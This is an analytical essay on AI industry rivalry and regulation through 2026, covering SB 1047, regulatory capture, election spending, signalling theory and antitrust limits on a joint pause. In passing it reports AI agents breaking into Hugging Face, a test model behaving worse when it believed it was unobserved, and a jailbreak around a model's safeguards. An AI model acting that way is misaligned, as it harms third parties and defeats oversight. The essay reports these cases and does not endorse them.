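SB 1047 partly allowed for the fact that open-weight developers cannot withdraw a model. It required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. But before release, the developer had to consider what people might do to the model afterwards, including removing its safeguards. If a modified copy posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, the developer could not release the original.

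The original developer broadly remained responsible for a modified copy until someone spent more than $10 million on further training. In its July letter, Anthropic had proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Every covered model cost more than $100 million, so the 10% figure would always have applied. If Meta had released a model that cost $500 million to train, another company could have spent up to $50 million altering it before becoming responsible for it. Anthropic wanted to spare smaller companies that adapt existing models. Its amendment would have done so, but it would also have left open-weight developers responsible for more of the modified copies.

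The disclosure laws are easier on open models, because a developer can describe its tests whether or not it releases the weights. It may never hear of an incident on someone else's computer, but it can't be expected to report incidents it doesn't know about.

Anthropic's federal proposal would be much harder on developers of open-weight models. Its obligations for developers never mention these models, and several make little sense for them. A company cannot protect weights from theft while giving them away, and it cannot restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded. The risk assessment would also depend on a model's active safeguards, so a closed model might pass where an equally capable open one failed. A weak open model could still pass, because the agency could treat it as unsafe only if an assessment found a significant risk.

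Whatever its safety benefits, a rule that blocked strong open models would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competition. The Washington Examiner quotes Amodei telling senators that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path". Kahn reports that in August Amodei said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Anthropic did not include such rules in its June proposal, and this omission is the best evidence in the four texts for the charge of regulatory capture.

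### What research says about capture in AI policy

Researchers define capture more broadly than Sacks does. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as industry influence that results in a policy that harms the public interest. A law that is too weak can therefore be a result of capture.

Researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, research institutions and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors. One expert said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. Another thought AI developers were not yet seeking such barriers because their products were not commercially successful, which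 is clearly no longer true.

A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they need to spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. That comes close to describing Anthropic's position, and it fits SB 53 and much of the federal proposal. But writing these practices into law harms the public only if they are useless or keep better ones from being adopted.

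The experts' main fear also fits the history of the bills better than Sacks's charge does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In California, legislators removed audits to satisfy opponents. If this was capture, the companies that fought the bills deserve more of the blame than Anthropic, though Anthropic also asked for a weaker SB 1047. Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some accusations of capture that served the accuser's interests, including LeCun's in 2023.

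The 17 interviews are too few to show how often companies succeed in influencing policy across the industry, and most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy at that point. The interviews are more useful for describing the methods companies use. Experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer the debate towards some problems and away from others, in 15 interviews, and direct lobbying in 13. Anthropic sets an agenda in this sense when it issues warnings, as does Huang when he gives assurances that no new law is necessary.

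Newer work focuses on the same methods. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* compares AI companies' influence with that of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a summary of that research, mentions large donations to political parties and former policymakers who took jobs with AI companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes part of the danger to legislators' dependence on the companies' expertise. That dependence would matter more for Anthropic's federal proposal than for SB 53.

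*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. It still opposes a central AI regulator, partly because schools, hospitals, lawyers and other groups that AI threatens would press the regulator to protect them. An agency with the power to block models could therefore serve those groups rather than Anthropic.

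### When the government used such a power on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to shut the models down for everyone because it could not check the nationality of so many users. The department relied on export controls, which, according to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced against access to an AI model. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)).

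The government said it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic disputed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said applying this standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

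About two weeks later, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models returned on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare.

This fits poorly with a simple story of capture, in which officials use their powers to help the company that asked for them. Amodei had called for a government power to block or reverse releases, and the administration reversed two of Anthropic's. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security reports that some observers therefore suspected the government had singled Anthropic out. But OpenAI also had to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small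 group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), so Anthropic's closest rival gained less from the episode than it might have.

The order also lacked most of the limits in Anthropic's proposal. Under that proposal, the agency would have needed one of the listed violations to act, would have had to hold other developers' equally capable models to the same standard, and would have faced quick court review. The agency could still have legally restricted Fable 5 if an outside evaluator had agreed that the bypass made the model a significant catastrophic risk.

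Sacks could reply that he accused Anthropic of pursuing a strategy of capture, and that such a strategy can fail. Under the definition used by Wei and colleagues, a failed attempt is not capture, but it would still be evidence about Anthropic's intentions. The withdrawal order therefore does not disprove his accusation. It shows that Anthropic had little control over this administration in June, and that asking for a power to block models was a risky way to seek an advantage.

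Anthropic's requests are better evidence of what it intended. In 2024 it asked for officials to have less discretion, and in 2026 it accepted more but proposed ways to limit it. A company counting on friendly regulators would normally want them to have broad discretion. However, Anthropic left the treatment of open-weight models vague in a text that otherwise carefully limited the agency's power, which is evidence that it was counting on friendly regulators.

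## Do the leaders act on what they say?

An executive gives up almost nothing by calling a rival a liar or asking Congress for a law. Turning away customers, losing a government contract or giving millions to a political campaign is expensive, so these acts are better evidence of what the leaders believe, unless they also get something they want in return.

### Three kinds of real conflict

Hostility between two executives may be posturing, or it may be real in one or more of three ways. Their interests may clash, so that one company gains what the other loses. They may hold different beliefs, as Amodei and Huang do about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Or they may dislike each other.

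| Source of the hostility | How one would expect the leaders to behave |
|---|---|
| Clashing interests | They fight where money is at stake and cooperate where it pays. |
| Different beliefs | They keep their positions even when this becomes expensive. |
| Personal dislike | They turn down profitable deals and attack when they have nothing to gain. |
| Posturing | They change the message with the audience and do business as usual. |

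A single remark is rarely enough to show which of these explanations applies. When Amodei called Huang's account of his views an outrageous lie, he may have been protecting Anthropic's reputation, correcting an error and losing his temper at the same time.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Two economic models help with this problem. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is about an employer who cannot tell which applicants are productive. In his main example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive one is worth 2. Education does not improve anyone's work, but each unit of it costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least one and a half units of education and 1 to everyone else, the less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, and so does not enrol. The more productive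 worker enrols, because they spend only 0.75 to gain 1. The employer can then tell the two apart by their education.

A sacrifice is a credible signal of belief because it is harder to justify for someone who doesn't think it will achieve anything. An executive who really fears Chinese AI expects some protection from refusing Chinese customers, while one who is pretending gets only the publicity.

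In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what a listener can learn from an expert who faces no penalty for lying. The expert knows the true value of something and advises the listener, who then chooses an action. The listener wants the action to match the true value, but the expert wants it to be somewhat higher. Suppose the value is the danger of AI on a scale from 0 to 1, every level is equally likely at the outset, and the expert wants regulation 0.1 stricter than the listener does. The listener can't trust an exact figure, because the expert would inflate it. But the expert can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.3. After hearing "below", the listener would choose regulation of 0.15, and after hearing "above", 0.65. An expert who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants regulation of 0.4, which is midway between the two. If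 the danger is lower, the expert prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, 0.65, so the expert does best by telling the truth in either case.

If the expert wanted regulation 0.25 stricter than the listener did, the listener would learn nothing from what the expert said. A warning or reassurance from someone with a stake in the outcome can therefore be useful, but only as a rough guide, and it is less useful the further the speaker's interests are from the listener's.

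A calculation shows how much it matters what a company gives up by acting. Suppose an observer at first thinks a company is equally likely to believe its own warnings or to be faking them, then sees one of the acts below. The percentages are invented, but the comparison between them is reasonable.

| Act | Chance if the company is sincere | Chance if it is faking | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
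|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a law that also suits its business | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Gives up revenue and gets nothing back | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Gives up revenue but wins useful publicity | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| Drops an expensive promise | 30% | 60% | 33% |

The probability in the last column is the sincere company's chance divided by the sum of the two chances. An act barely changes this probability if nearly any company in the same position would do it. So Anthropic's support for safety laws is weak evidence that it fears AI, and Nvidia's lobbying against export controls is weak evidence that Huang thinks the controls harm the United States, though neither act is evidence of insincerity.

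### Nvidia's investment in Anthropic

On 18 November 2025, less than four months after Amodei's "outrageous lie" remark, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion, according to *Microsoft and NVIDIA to Invest in Anthropic* (Bowden, 2025). Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which would run Claude on Nvidia's chips, and to contract for up to a gigawatt more (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (Axios, 2025) described the deal as a sign that the largest AI developers and cloud companies were tying their models and chips together even though they compete.

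The deal was good business for both companies, so it is poor evidence about either man's beliefs. Some of Nvidia's money would return to it when Microsoft bought chips to serve Anthropic, and Anthropic got compute it needed. The deal does suggest that personal dislike was not strong enough to prevent a profitable agreement. It also fits a clash of interests, because the two companies want opposite things in China and much the same thing in American data centres.

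Amodei's comparison with North Korea at Davos, two months after the deal, is more revealing. Someone who was only posturing would have had a good reason to stop criticizing Nvidia once it had become an investor and a supplier. The risk was limited, though, because Anthropic already ran its models on two other kinds of chip, and Nvidia had little to gain from harming a company in which it had agreed to invest up to $10 billion.

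### Why Nvidia restricted Claude

In mid-September 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia had limited its use of Anthropic's models. The report came out the day before Amodei and Huang spoke at Dreamforce, and readers could easily have taken it as part of the two men's quarrel.

The cause seems to have been more ordinary. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it began keeping customers' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. AI寒武纪 explains in *反噬来了，英伟达限制使用 Anthropic 模型* that this overrode Anthropic's earlier agreements with some businesses to keep nothing. Anthropic said it needed the records for safety. A person planning a cyberattack might spread the work over many conversations and accounts, so the company could detect the plan only by comparing them.

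Nvidia kept using Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, but moved the monitoring of its supply chain to its own Nemotron models. The data-analysis company Palantir and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton also set limits. According to Baystreet.ca's *Nvidia To Curb A.I. Model Use As Concerns Grow*, Nvidia wanted guarantees about its intellectual property from OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Nvidia's restrictions therefore do not look like a personal vendetta.

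The episode complicates Huang's argument that market forces will keep AI safe. Customers did put pressure on an AI company, but they objected to a practice meant partly to protect other people from attack. Their reasons were sound, since a chip designer's secrets are valuable and it is not responsible for the danger to others.

Keeping these records is also some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because it annoyed some very large customers in the year the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the records also help Anthropic catch competitors who copy its models, so it had a commercial reason to keep them.

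### Election money

Most of the AI industry's money in the 2026 congressional elections went through two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and favors light regulation, with a single national standard that overrides state laws. Public First began a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

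Four people gave more than 90% of the $80.8 million that Leading the Future's committees reported raising, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025.

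On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, the nonprofit that runs the Public First network (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July, with aims that included tighter chip export controls as well as safety laws (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic made both gifts on the condition that nobody use them to influence any candidate's election.

The condition matters less than it seems to. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, with $20 million from Anthropic and about $60 million from other donors (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). By the end of September, the nonprofit had passed roughly $24 million to its three super PACs, according to the donor lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*. It could have paid all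 of that from the other donors' gifts. But because Anthropic was paying for the public education, more of the other donors' money was free for campaigning. The public cannot check who those donors are, because this type of nonprofit may keep their names secret, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises the network for this.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

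After that, both networks became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews attacked her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, over the industry's money, calling her "Data Center Darline".

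| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for and against candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Backed winners in November | A Democrat in Florida's 25th district, and candidates in safe seats | House Democrats in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California; a Republican senator in Nebraska |
| Backed losers in November | Republicans in the South Carolina Senate race and in House races in Montana and North Carolina | House Republicans in Texas (two), Alabama and Florida |

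The totals are not final. Gage (2026) used a different tracker in *The AI factions* and put total spending by committees on Leading the Future's side at $27.9 million on 6 November. Estimates for all AI super PACs combined ranged from $72.3 million to $79 million.

In Florida's 25th district, the two networks backed opposing candidates. Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost. Public First's winners in California included Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. But the Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the wave. Public First's wins and losses split almost perfectly by party, which suggests that the wave explains most of its results.

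### What the donations reveal

The donations, which funded an $8 million effort to keep one state legislator out of Congress, make it very hard to believe that the whole dispute over regulation is staged. They are weaker evidence that the leaders believe what they say, because each side paid for policies that would suit its business. Anthropic could also easily afford its $40 million. At its rate of revenue in the first half of 2026, the company took in that much in about eleven hours.

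Smaller gifts from individuals may be better evidence. Amodei gave Public First's main super PAC $1 million in May, and three of Anthropic's technical staff gave it about $1.9 million between them in June. All four probably own shares in Anthropic and might gain if its rivals had to follow stricter rules. But a Google DeepMind employee gave the same committee $250,000, and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000 although OpenAI's president was funding the other side. An employee of Meta's superintelligence lab gave $50,000 to each of the network's two party arms. Anthropic's commercial interests cannot explain why people at competing companies would pay to support rules on their own employers, so at least some of the fear inside the industry is real.

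The fundraising was partly for show. By early July the networks claimed to have raised more than $200 million between them, according to CNBC (2026). Their disclosed spending on candidates came to about $64 million. Some of the difference went on issue advertising, which those figures exclude, and Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election. But a large fund can frighten legislators before anyone spends it. Sledge describes how the AI committees copied this method from a cryptocurrency super PAC, which built up a huge sum in 2024 and used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry.

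Sacks backs Innovation Council Action, a group that planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

### Lobbyists

Companies also pay lobbyists to talk to officials directly. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI hired 307 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* cites this count from an analysis by the campaign group Issue One.

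These disclosures only help a little in judging whether the leaders are sincere. American law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills and agencies it concerns, but not what they asked for, such as whether they wanted a chip bill strengthened, weakened or defeated. If Anthropic were privately asking for tougher rules on its rivals than it supports in public, or Nvidia for weaker export controls than Huang defends on stage, the filings would not show it. In April Anthropic set up a corporate political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties and takes at most $5,000 a year from each employee (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)). Many large companies have one, so AnthroPAC is not evidence of anything unusual.

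### What Anthropic gave up

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. It had long barred customers in China itself, but Chinese groups could still buy through foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic put the lost revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars, against annual revenue running at about $5 billion. That was a serious sacrifice for a company that was losing money, and it matched what Amodei says about chips. The ban also helped Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese developers to copy Claude and by pleasing officials who worry about China. Its main American competitors did not adopt the same rule at the time, which suggests they did not think those benefits were worth the lost revenue.

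Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 had more serious consequences for the company. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

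Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, only about 1% of its revenue for the first half of the year. The label was far more dangerous because it threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that works for the military. Anthropic had several days' warning and could have avoided all this by giving way. It gained some admirers, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But nobody could have counted on that, and a company that cared only about revenue would be unlikely to pick a fight with the president to get it.

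The refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept losses for a principle. It is weaker evidence that they hold the beliefs Huang and Sacks dispute, because a person can object to autonomous weapons without expecting a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" or thinking that the government should be able to block new models.

### What Anthropic took back

Anthropic has also dropped principles when they became expensive. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that a business could hardly run on the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Only months earlier he had warned that autocracies must not gain power through AI. He distinguished between taking a government's money and building data centres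 on its territory, which he still thought dangerous. The distinction is real, but it also allowed Anthropic to accept Gulf investment.

Anthropic made a more important retreat in the last week of February 2026, the same week as the break with the Pentagon. Since 2023 it had promised to pause the training of more dangerous models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. It now dropped the promise to pause alone. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The new policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

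The change follows from Amodei's argument that a careful company that stops alone only lets a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic already knew this argument when it made the promise in 2023. The promise was a valuable signal because keeping it might one day require a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it as that day came closer. Outsiders now have less reason to rely on its other voluntary commitments, such as the access it offers to embedded evaluators.

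The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, made a similar complaint in a statement it organised on 18 November 2026. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and would have been dismayed if Anthropic had paused. The signers therefore agreed that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings, but disagreed about which of the two it should change.

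These acts suggest that Anthropic accepts large losses to restrict who uses its models and what for, but not losses so large that it would fall behind the frontier. One would expect this if Amodei believes what he says, including that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, but also if the company values its reputation and values winning even more. Anthropic would have made the February retreat in either case, so the retreat does not show which explanation is right.

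### Sam Altman on licensing

Altman's position has moved further than any other leader's. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licences. *Time* reported a month later that OpenAI had quietly lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation around the world. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, even though the bill would not have required licences.

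By the spring of 2025, OpenAI was asking the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws. That May, Altman returned to the Senate and said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Brockman's gift to Leading the Future followed in September. Altman changed direction again in February 2026, when he told a summit in Delhi that the world urgently needed some regulation and might need an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. That September, he responded favourably to Amodei's plan for pacing.

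People should change their minds when the evidence changes, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 was new evidence. Amodei also moved during these years, from supporting disclosure rules to supporting a power to block releases. But Altman's turn in 2025 is harder to explain this way, because models had become more capable since 2023 and nothing had made them obviously safer. The politics had changed, with an administration hostile to regulation in office and Chinese competition now a major worry in Washington. Altman's positions follow the political mood closely enough that his support for pacing deserves little weight until OpenAI gives something up for it.

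Amodei adjusts his tone as well. A week after Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, Amodei wrote that he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI. He softened his language but still supported California's law, whereas Altman changed the policy he was asking for.

Stan reports that in October 2026 Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then OpenAI's president and his wife had together put $25 million into AI political spending.

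### Is fear good marketing?

Several critics think AI companies frighten people to advertise their models, because a model that sounds capable of hacking a bank also sounds capable of doing a bank's accounts. This suspicion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI, where Amodei and Clark then worked, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Many researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

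The more specific charge is that companies time alarming research to help sales. Anthropic published its report on the Chinese hacking campaign on 13 November 2025, five days before the Nvidia deal and eleven days before it released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4.5. This could be a coincidence, because Anthropic often has something to sell. If it makes a major commercial announcement every three weeks, a report published on a random day has a two-in-three chance of falling within a week of one. The timing would support the charge only if Anthropic's warnings clustered around launches more than chance would predict, and nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

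The content of the warnings is more informative. Some of them also work as advertising for the product. When it announced its July donation, Anthropic argued for regulation by pointing out that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected defenders, which reduced its sales but also made many other companies want it.

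Other warnings are bad advertising because they describe behavior that businesses do not want in an assistant. Anthropic reported that Claude had invented passwords during the hacking campaign, and that a test model behaved worse when it believed nobody was watching. A company that used fear only to sell its products would publish the flattering warnings and leave these out.

Anthropic's safety reports have also driven some customers away. According to AI寒武纪, one report mentioned a scan of about 481 million interactions. Anthropic presumably wanted to show how thoroughly it looked for trouble, but companies concluded that it could read their data. A large American utility dropped a plan to test critical power equipment with Fable because it could not get a guarantee that Anthropic would keep none of its data.

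The charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing is partly right. Claims about a model's power help to sell it, which is a reason to discount them. Claims that a company cannot fully control its own model are much harder to explain as marketing. Reassurance can be marketing too. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone who builds AI, and if the public became frightened and governments slowed the industry, Nvidia would lose far more than Anthropic could gain.

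### Nvidia and Meta

The same test is difficult to apply to Huang, because he has rarely had to choose between his stated beliefs and Nvidia's sales. He says that national security comes first. Nvidia did stop supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, but only after the government had asked for its sales records. Nvidia gave up about 2% of quarterly revenue when it halted H200 shipments in November 2026, and it announced the halt while Huang was out of his job. Huang gave $25 million for Trump's ballroom, as much as Andreessen gave in total to Leading the Future, and the gift bought goodwill from Trump, who decides what Nvidia may sell.

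Huang has kept pressing for access to China even though Nvidia could sell all its chips elsewhere, including before hostile senators in December, when silence would have been safer. This suggests that he really fears Huawei's growth. It does not show whether he fears it for the United States or for Nvidia, and he may not distinguish between the two.

Meta put $65 million into at least four political committees for the 2026 elections. One of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, supports state legislators who favour the AI industry. Meta's Brian Rice justified it by pointing to a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", Quartz reported. Another committee is for Democrats in Illinois and a third is for Republicans in Texas, according to Common Dreams, citing the *New York Times*. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta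 took back $25 million in October. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) found that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least a fifth of all contributions to outside groups in California's legislative races.

This spending fits Meta's interest in having fewer state laws to obey, but it is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's warning that a few companies might gain too much control, since most citizens cannot spend millions to choose the people who regulate them. The decision to keep Muse Wonder closed is stronger evidence against him. Opening the weights would have been expensive, so it would have shown that he valued openness for its own sake. He had said for years that openness was good for everyone, yet he kept Meta's best model closed once Meta had one worth charging for. Meta did give something up by holding back the Muse agent for several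 months, but a company has ordinary commercial reasons not to launch a faulty product.

LeCun did more to back up his words than Zuckerberg did. He left one of the industry's most prominent research jobs, at Meta, because he thought the language models it was spending billions on were a dead end. His start-up raised roughly $1 billion, which made leaving less risky than it sounds. But he had already held this view at Meta, where he worked with people who disagreed and it brought him no obvious advantage. He almost certainly believes what he says about language models, whether or not he is right about Anthropic's motives.

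## What the disputes did to attempts at cooperation in 2026

People in the AI industry tried three times in 2026 to agree on how to handle dangerous models. In July, more than 1,200 employees of rival companies signed a joint statement. In September, Amodei asked the companies to slow down together, and at the end of that month six of them signed a safety accord at the White House. Amodei, Huang and Zuckerberg all signed the accord, but it has no provision for slowing down.

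### The July statement

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They worried most that AI systems would start designing their successors faster than people could understand or control them. They did not yet ask any company to slow down.

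Amodei signed the statement, along with several of Anthropic's other founders. Other signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Zhao's signature is the most surprising, because that same month Zuckerberg was complaining that other labs talked about little but doom. Evidently not all of Meta's senior researchers shared his view. But the statement did not commit the signatories' employers to anything, so Zhao could sign it without changing Meta's policy.

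Altman also supported the effort. He told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The request was mild, but it addressed the problem that had caused a bolder one to fail in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that no lab could be confident the others would follow. A way to check whether rivals had stopped might change that. Anthropic had written in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

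### Who would slow down in September

Amodei published his plan for pacing on 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk backed it. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described their support as a rare case of competing labs agreeing on something so critical.

Altman had explained his change of heart in July, saying that the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He told a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. Leo Gao, who works for him, went further and compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

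Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The companies were working together even though they compete for the same customers and OpenAI's president was funding a campaign against the kind of laws Anthropic supports.

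Huang and Zuckerberg refused on 15 September. Huang argued that a company could pause by itself without a new law, and Zuckerberg argued that every lab already had good reasons to train its models safely. Neither accepted Amodei's premise that companies could solve the problem only by acting together.

Zuckerberg's refusal was the more serious obstacle. Meta trains frontier models, so it could take customers from any group of companies that slowed down without it. Nvidia mainly supplies chips, so developers could slow down without its consent. But Huang had influence with Trump, and the companies that wanted to slow down also wanted the government's help.

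### What an antitrust waiver would allow

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

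Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general.

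The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a rival may carry on. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A formal agreement to pause together carries the most legal risk. Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make it effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

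An antitrust waiver would let the companies decide together, without risking antitrust liability, matters such as which test results should stop a training run and for how long. In his essay, Amodei called for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. An article in Lawfare suggested modelling a law on the antitrust exemption that already lets companies share information about cybersecurity. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring every developer to stop when its models reached a specified level of danger, since companies obeying a law would not be conspiring. On that view, a waiver is a substitute for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon.

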